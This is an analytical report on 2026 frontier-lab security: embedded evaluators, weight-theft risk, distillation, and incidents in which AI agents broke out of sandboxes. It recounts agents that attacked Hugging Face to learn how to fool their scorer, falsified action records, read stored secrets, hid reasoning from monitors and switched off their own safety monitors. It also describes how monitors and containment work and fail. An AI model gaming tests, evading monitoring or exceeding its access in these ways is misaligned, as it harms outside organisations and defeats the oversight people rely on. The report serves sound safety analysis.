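On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Two of them, Transluce and Goodfire, are research labs that study how models behave and what happens inside them. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on passages from OpenAI's announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Extent |
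|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether anyone would be able to tell | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, still depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
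| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

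Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce will take no payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, which outsiders have no other way to study. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disagreements to that committee.

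This is much less than the "employee level" access Altman promised, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

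Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. That makes it hard for an employee to report something management would prefer to keep quiet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to this control over interviews and to the different terms OpenAI set for each assessor.

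OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In its announcement, OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the voluntary White House accord it had signed in September. The announcement did not mention Altman's earlier pledge, and the three dismissed researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from that pledge.

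The assessments could still reveal important problems. METR will be able to examine model checkpoints and monitoring records from a frontier training run and choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

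Of the four, Goodfire is the hardest to describe as an inspector. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour, which thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, the government inspectors who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people at a frontier lab, he said, would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents, and some would still go unread. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more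 positive, calling the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had asked for.

The inspections so far have been small relative to companies with thousands of employees. Apollo's pilot comes to 24 person-months, and METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took about six and a half. Evaluators can use AI models to read more, but in the Hugging Face inquiry the researchers who did so found that the models had significantly worse judgement than people. A small team does better with a narrow question than with a judgement about the whole company, as the three-week tests of monitoring showed. Rotating evaluators would help stop them from growing too close to the people they work beside, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems.

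Bank examiners also have legal powers that no embedded evaluator has. They work for a regulator that can demand records and order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't choose them or end the inspection. In the United States, their detailed findings are normally confidential, but the regulator can act on them without publishing them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. It can influence the company only by persuading its staff or publishing its findings, so redactions weaken METR's position much more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner's.

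## How secure the companies are in practice

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A lab at SL3 should be able to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, but not a state. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

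### Standing on RAND's scale

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, supported the claim on the record. She told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what a lab needs against a state as capable as China. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Rosen thinks the labs would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. These changes resemble RAND's measures for SL4 and SL5, and Rosen accepts that they could slow the development of new models. She also thinks the companies would need help from the US government, including classified assessments of the threats they face.

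Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep cooperating on the problem.

Anthropic had already conceded part of the criticism. According to Gupta, it acknowledged in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. It said it was investing in stronger safeguards and did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. This is better evidence than an anonymous rating, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. RAND expects a lab at SL3 to stop most insiders, so Anthropic may fall below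 that level if it cannot stop sophisticated ones. This would not follow if Anthropic meant only insiders who work for a state.

A lab just below SL3 can claim only SL2, which RAND designed to protect against professionals who make a moderate effort. Gupta takes the ratings to suggest that the companies can deter cybercriminals, which would follow if they were at SL3 rather than just below it. RAND published its detailed list of SL3 controls only in August 2026 and expected a lab to need six to 12 months to put them in place. A lab that started from nothing when the list came out would finish between February and August 2027.

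A theft could also do more harm than before. In the same week, US officials disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that could break some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and national security information. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", though in a joint statement with other officials it said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Someone who stole the weights of a model with that ability could use the model without either company's permission.

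Neither Daily Sabah nor Gupta gives a rating for Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so the reported assessments support no comparison with those labs.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic calls its safeguards for more dangerous models ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. ASL-3 covers both the protection of weights and what customers can get a model to do, while RAND's similarly named SL3 covers only the protection of weights.

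Anthropic's February 2026 risk report divided its ASL-3 measures against chemical and biological weapons into seven parts. Five deal mostly with misuse: real-time classifiers, later checks of recorded conversations, investigations of hostile groups, rapid responses to new attacks, and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The other two are access controls and security for the model weights. The upload limits that Rinberg says Anthropic has adopted are part of weight security.

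By August 2026, Anthropic was also treating weight security as a defence against its own models. The risk report's appendix on internal monitoring lists weight security alongside sandboxes, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block a model's actions. Thiergart and colleagues likewise expect defences against state spies to help against a model that tries to copy itself.

In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had identified errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think the errors created a significant risk with that model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. Over the next five months, it released several models more capable than Mythos Preview.

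### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI described its security in some detail as early as 2024. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the company had built a tool called AccessManager that gave researchers only the permissions they needed and only for a limited time. Several people had to approve changes to infrastructure, and OpenAI had special controls for the weights of unreleased models. Time-limited access and joint approval are good defences against a stolen password.

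OpenAI's security measures did not contain its own models. OpenAI has acknowledged that in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, the models also compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure. A human intruder with access to the same environment could presumably have exploited the same weaknesses.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped much of its research and rebuilt the environment. It said in August that it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then opened a more limited route for running code and reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could resume. A significant number were still paused on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environment first, and said its research had been greatly disrupted and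 delayed.

The new requirements are based on the assumption that some part of the system will fail. They call for a stronger sandbox for any job that runs model-written code and any software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. OpenAI designed the network controls so that taking over one job or supporting service does not give an intruder access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, because a flaw in one could expose every job connected to it. And it reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs keep even when they don't need them.

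Frontier training now runs inside layers of containment. Code that escapes the sandbox should still be confined to the virtual machine, and code that escapes both should have no access to the live internet.

OpenAI is also investing in automated tests in which its own models repeatedly attack these barriers. People can test a system thoroughly only now and then, and engineers may introduce a new vulnerability the day after a test ends. Models can keep testing as the system changes. But they may overlook the same flaws each time, and a misaligned model might not report what it found, so outside testers remain useful even if they come rarely.

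On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced the new controls, a model in training got limited access to the internet through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. In October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The September failure shows that a written requirement to isolate a network is weak evidence that the network is isolated. The rebuilding may still have been useful, since OpenAI had not finished it and its monitoring caught the model quickly.

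OpenAI built most of this to contain its models, and only some of it would hinder a thief. Fewer standing privileges and better security logs help with both containment and theft. But isolating the training environment doesn't protect the copies of the weights that OpenAI uses to serve customers, or models that its employees have connected to the internet and to internal systems. A lab's position on RAND's scale also depends on how many people can copy the weights, how many copies exist and how well the lab screens its staff. OpenAI doesn't answer those questions in its posts about its research environment.

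### Known breaches

The most serious breach of access that Anthropic has disclosed involved its contractors. According to the Russian-language news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), Anthropic learned in April 2026 that several of them had found a vulnerability and obtained an API key, a secret code that lets a program use a model. The key gave access to models including Mythos Preview, one of the most powerful at the time. The contractors did not have the model's weights, so Anthropic could end their access by cancelling the key.

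Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report, along with a much longer failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) traces the longer failure to May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons. For the next 11 months, those classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, and about 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations there. The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for its own employees. It turned off both blocking and logging, so none of the traffic reached Anthropic's monitoring systems.

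To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check the raw transcripts of all the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Reviewers read 62 closely, and Anthropic found no clear malicious use. This is fairly reassuring about the contractors, although 62 is only about 5% of the suspicious conversations, and the result depends on how well Sonnet 5 sorted the rest. Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems is less reassuring, because it had not considered the contractor platforms a possible source of risk in its February risk report, written while the gap was still open.

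No theft of a current frontier model's weights appears to be publicly known. The known failures at Anthropic and OpenAI involved access to models, missing safeguards, or models getting out of their sandboxes. RAND's 2024 study counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, but leading models were far less capable then than in 2026.

### Distillation

A rival may not need to steal weights if it can distil the model, training its own on the original's answers. For a prompt *x* and a saved answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training reduces

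*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁), summed over *t* = 1 to *n*

where *p* is the probability that the new model gives to the next token of the saved answer. *L* falls as the new model becomes more likely to write what the original wrote. The calculation uses only prompts and answers, which any customer can collect.

Labs use distillation legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but they object when a competitor distills their models without permission. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this "an industrial-scale, covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities".

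In its largest accusation, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to people linked to Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, according to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026), a Hungarian report that cites Reuters. Anthropic also said that two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had been passing some of their users' conversations to Claude without telling them. This gives a developer answers to real users' questions, and its requests look more like ordinary traffic than invented prompts would. OpenAI has had a similar problem. Its *Security* news page lists a report from 30 September on a coordinated distillation campaign that the company disrupted.

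A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, running the model for all 151 billion tokens would cost about $755,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper limit RAND gave in 2024. Customers pay more than the running cost, but even ten times as much would be about a tenth of the $78 million estimated for training GPT-4. The rival still has to pay for its own training and needs a decent model to start from.

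A distilled copy is usually weaker than the original, whereas stolen weights would give the thief the whole model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions speculation that distillation helped DeepSeek in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026, but notes that neither quite matched the leading American models. AISI and CAISI also found Kimi K3 worse at hacking than those models.

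Labs defend against distillation mainly by monitoring. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans the accounts behind them and refuses traffic from the networks of certain organisations. Some campaigns are easy to recognise because the prompts try to make Claude reveal its full reasoning. The reasoning is especially useful for training because a new model can learn from it how to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself. Anthropic therefore has its models summarise their reasoning for users. This would hinder outside evaluators, who want the full chain of thought, so labs have to make exceptions for people they trust.

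None of this stops a company from buying records of conversations that other people had with Claude for their own purposes. Monitoring can't detect this from the conversations, because the original users did nothing unusual. Unauthorised resellers also let customers get around regional restrictions. Tom's Hardware concludes that stopping distillation entirely may be difficult, and that recommendations from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, will probably raise its cost without ending it.

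The evidence for particular campaigns comes almost entirely from the labs, which want protection from cheaper competitors. China has rejected the accusations. A lab can count suspicious exchanges on its own servers fairly well, but linking them to a company is harder when they arrive through resellers and false accounts. Measuring how much a rival's model improved as a result is harder still, because it would require the rival's training records.

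### Exposure through outside evaluators

An evaluator with access to unreleased models or models without safeguards also becomes a target. In February 2026, METR (2026) described its precautions. Staff had to log in with a phishing-resistant method, and could log in to most services only from approved devices. Only approved programs could run on METR's computers, and researchers could read transcripts only from models they had permission to use. In the next three months, METR had two security incidents, which it later called near misses.

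In March, a researcher ran AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. The researcher had written the application with heavy help from AI, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off. For several days, anyone on the internet could reach the server, which held an API key for METR's general account. An attacker took the key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* notes that this was the credits' commercial value and not METR's loss, because the AI developer had supplied them for free.

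Nobody noticed, partly because the credits were free and METR had no bill to check. The key also had no spending limit. METR's evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens and often produce odd error messages, so heavy use looked normal. The server belonged to the researcher, so METR's precautions for its own computers did not apply to it.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally left one of its databases open to queries from the public. The database was supposed to contain only material from public models, but some sensitive data had got into it by mistake. An independent researcher found the flaw, reported it and received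 a reward.

The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data. METR had taken the entry point offline soon after the warning, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the flaw.

| METR's category of data | What it includes | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Results and transcripts on its website | Nothing to protect |
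| General model access | Keys for public models, unpublished results about them | Attacker stole a key in March |
| Sensitive model access | Private models, hidden reasoning, models without safeguards | Some outputs were open to a possible query in May; METR believes the attackers did not read them |
| Highly sensitive | Architecture, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | No known access |

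Keeping these categories apart limited the damage. The attacker entered the server of a researcher who had no access to sensitive data, so the stolen key worked only for models that anyone can pay to use. The May incident is more worrying because the separation had failed, and METR learned of it from a stranger. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications to separate infrastructure and added alerts for unusual use of keys (METR, 2026). It published its account on 31 August, after showing it to several AI companies and making minor changes to the wording.

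A lab can avoid some of this exposure by bringing evaluators to its own offices. According to CNA, when one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring in the summer, OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. An attacker who broke into METR at that time would not have found OpenAI's code on METR's machines. The evaluators could still remember what they had read, and AI companies fear that evaluators might take secrets to a rival.

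The same test shows what a lab can miss by keeping outsiders away. The two researchers found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. If that user could reach the weights, perhaps the agent could too. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. When the attacker is a determined state, two carefully supervised visitors probably add less risk than a flaw like that one, as long as the lab fixes what they find.

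Outside contractors can also create openings that let a model out. Three unauthorised intrusions by Claude models that Anthropic reported in July began with another organisation's misconfigured test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### What silence about theft proves

How much comfort to take from the absence of known thefts depends on what a thief would do with the weights. Suppose that the chance of a theft in some period is *p*, and that a theft would become public with probability *d*. If nothing becomes public, the chance that a theft took place anyway is

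*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose *p* is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Criminals who stole a model might demand a ransom, sell copies or post the file online, so *d* could be as high as 90%. The lack of public cases would then lower the estimated chance that a theft has happened from 10% to about 1%. A state that wanted the model for its own use would keep the theft secret, so *d* might be only 5%, and the estimate would fall only to about 9.5%. The lack of public cases is therefore decent evidence that no criminal gang has taken and spread a frontier model, but almost no evidence about intelligence services. This fits what RAND's national security experts said about the secrecy of top state operations.

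The absence of a reported breach is evidence that a lab is secure only if the lab would have noticed one. Anthropic didn't notice missing safeguards for 11 months because the same fault had switched off the logs, and METR didn't notice for three weeks that a thief was using its account heavily. Slowly copying model weights would be harder to notice than either. Anthropic wrote that discovering its fault made it think other problems it did not know about were more likely.

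The lab must also be willing to disclose what it knows. thezvi credits Anthropic for publishing alarming facts in August that it did not have to disclose, assuming it did not leave out the worst of them. Members of Congress have been less satisfied. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, faults Anthropic for not fully answering which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. The letter also asks whether Anthropic can now affirm that the three intrusions it found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones.

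## What the 2026 incidents showed about each safeguard

In 2026, AI agents in training or under test repeatedly reached real computer systems they had no permission to use. The largest known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI and a group of outside researchers have each published a long account of it, so readers can follow what each safeguard did from day to day.

### Two months of warning signs

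About two months before the break-in, OpenAI's agents began misusing a shared service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes in OpenAI's research environment. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking other agents for it. OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation, but others found the note, added their own and began using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report.

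An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the later alerts did not know how significant the message board was.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, took administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

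The agents carried on until 4 July, when their heavy use crashed the service. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI discovered the full extent of the takeover. It took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. US Senator Blumenthal's letter to OpenAI (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

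### The break-in and its discovery

Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, and one of them set up a new message board that day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the board by 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

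On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online. The agents got into the company's production systems the next day. Over the weekend they ran code on dozens of servers and gained access to databases, internal messaging and private source code. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not involved.

According to the blogger Dubach, Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July, and its report covers 17,613 recorded actions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and said it had informed law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company knew a system of AI agents was responsible but not which model they ran on.

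OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and did not yet know that its agents were the attackers.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials in the research environment. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, which set off the alert. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had taken control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including keys for OpenAI's security tools.

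On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI could identify its own agents partly because Hugging Face had kept good records and was willing to compare them. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

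OpenAI took longer to find every copy of the research model. By 23 July, its staff had reported shutting down all work that used this family of models, but they then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Why the agents attacked

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents there had probably been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat.

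The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got each answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better could help if the agents were mainly looking for them, but it would do little about agents that already had the answers and were trying to disguise how they got them. Removing the impossible tasks, or rewarding an agent for reporting that it is stuck, would probably help more. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification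 or stopping.

OpenAI reviewed old records and found that earlier training had rewarded the research model for getting around faulty tasks by tampering with its environment. This kind of probing had become more common during one training run. OpenAI had monitors on many of its frontier training runs at the time, but it measured the trend only after the incident.

The agents also influenced each other. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real systems, paused, and then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

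Wijk and colleagues think that the group of agents did things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. This is a problem for capability tests that score agents one at a time, because a lab could measure one agent's abilities correctly and still be unprepared for hundreds of agents sharing discoveries.

### What the outside investigation could check

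The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them use AI models heavily to analyse the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, but they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

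Their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. Most public information about the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting those events favorably. To its credit, it published unflattering details, including the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

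The investigators found that at least 20% of the agents in their data had expressed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. Arora made a stronger claim to The Indian Express, that one in five had actually tried. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked contained some false entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI, however, wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts that the investigators read, but neither report settles whether they are.

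The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people. They seldom tried to disguise their chain of thought, which described the cheating and the attack quite openly. METR had seen the same openness when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and had concluded that OpenAI would probably notice more serious misbehaviour too. The agents were still open in July, but OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on those tests.

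METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour, whether the planned fixes would work, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. It also suggests quicker, narrower investigations to establish the basic facts, which are closer to what it did at OpenAI.

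### Replaying the attack

In August, OpenAI said that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In October it gave a more precise result, which Business Today reports came from replaying the recorded activity with its new safeguards in place. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff would have had time to stop the attack even if they had responded as slowly as they did on 19 July.

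This is weaker evidence than a live test would be, because OpenAI had improved its monitors' recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident while investigating it. A monitor should do well on a case its developers have just studied in detail, but may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

The agents in a recording also can't react to being watched. In OpenAI's experiment with a decoy system, GPT-6 Astra wrote down less of its reasoning when it knew a monitor was present. Agents that spent days trying to fool a scorer might have put similar effort into fooling a monitor if they had known about it.

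The replay measured only when an alert would have gone out, but OpenAI's problem in the summer was partly that people did not act on alerts. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in, far more warning than the replayed alert would have given, and staff let the test continue. The reports of the replay also don't include how many false alarms the same settings would have produced that week. If there had been hundreds, staff could have missed the important alert.

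It is not clear when the 30 minutes began. OpenAI's timeline shows agents on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. A lead of "more than 30 hours" fits better with a later escape, on the night of 9 July. Diario TI notes that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check of it.

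### A live escape in September

On 20 September, a model in training got onto the internet from an environment that should have had no access to it. It sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, one of which asked for the capital of France. OpenAI's monitors flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

This is better evidence about the monitors than the replay is, because the model was free to respond to its surroundings and nobody had prepared the monitors for that particular escape. It is also encouraging compared with July, when OpenAI took 11 days after the agents' return to the internet to get the alert that led to their discovery.

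Stopping the run went less well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand. A month earlier, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, had described new rules that required staff to pause a run immediately if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false.

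In this case, the delay seems to have done little harm. In July, the agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from first extracting data from Hugging Face to running commands on its servers, so a two-hour delay might have been short enough even then. But a more capable model might move faster, and an agent doesn't need two hours to send out a small file.

Monitors can also fail because an agent turns them off, as two of OpenAI's agents did in early October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. The company did not know whether the agents were following their instructions too eagerly or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

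### The pauses

OpenAI stopped work several times in response to these incidents. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

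The September escape came just over three weeks after that restart. OpenAI abandoned the model involved and paused training with tools for its most capable models. It resumed that training on 1 October, after 11 days.

These pauses were expensive, so they are good evidence that OpenAI will interrupt its research when something goes badly wrong, but they are weaker evidence that a pause makes the next run safe. OpenAI had used the summer pause to strengthen its research environment and test it against attack, yet in September the model found a gap that OpenAI had either missed during this work or that had appeared afterward. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told Bloomberg that the big question after September was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick fix and restart.

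All of these pauses were also reactive. On 27 June, when a short pause might have prevented the break-in, the staff on duty advised against one. OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who must approve its restart.

### Government websites

OpenAI learned of some incidents only by reviewing old records. In June, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September.

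The agent's task was to summarise public data on medical spending. When the website blocked one route of access, the agent tried another. Arora told The Indian Express that a monitoring system should treat this pattern as a red flag. The pattern would be fairly easy to detect, but flagging it would cause many false alarms, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from trying another way after a failure. A monitor would have to distinguish failures such as a broken link from refusals of permission.

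On 25 September, OpenAI confirmed that its models had also accessed information from US government websites during training and evaluation, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Hugging Face incident happened during a hacking test, where everyone knew the model was looking for weaknesses, but the Medicare incident happened during ordinary research that few people would have thought to supervise closely.

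### Tests by outside evaluators and at other labs

Outside evaluators have had similar accidents. After 122 test runs with live internet access, AISI found that an OpenAI model had used real accounts and services outside the exercise while trying to complete one of AISI's simulated networks. The model had also placed attack code on the public internet. According to OpenAI, the setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

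AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and brought the activity under control within about an hour. It had deliberately given the models internet access, so it relied mainly on detecting problems and responding quickly. The response worked once AISI had noticed the transfers, but the containment time doesn't measure how long the activity had gone on before then.

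OpenAI's post also covers an incident at Irregular, a contractor that tests models for AI companies. OpenAI dates the incident to 29 July. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also had breaches during evaluations, some of them in tests run with Irregular. When a contractor works for several labs, a mistake in one test environment can spread to all of them, but correcting it should also help them all.

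Anthropic has disclosed the most about its own cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

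Much less is public about the breaches at Google and Meta, but they show that the problem is not limited to OpenAI's research environment or to one company's way of training models.

### How long it took

The table gives the main dates. A dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Began | Noticed | Stopped | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board in OpenAI's training runs | 12 May | Late May, by an OpenAI team | 5 July | August |
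| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face; 20 July, by OpenAI | 13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| Attack on OpenAI's research systems | 9 July | 19 July, by a security tool | From 19 July, 5.5 hours after the alert | August |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June | August, by OpenAI | – | September |
| Intrusions by Anthropic's models | From April | By late July, in Anthropic's review | – | 30 July |
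| AISI's tests of OpenAI models | – | 28 July, by AISI's security monitoring | About an hour later | – |
| Internet access during OpenAI's training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes, by OpenAI's monitors | More than 2 hours later | 25 September |

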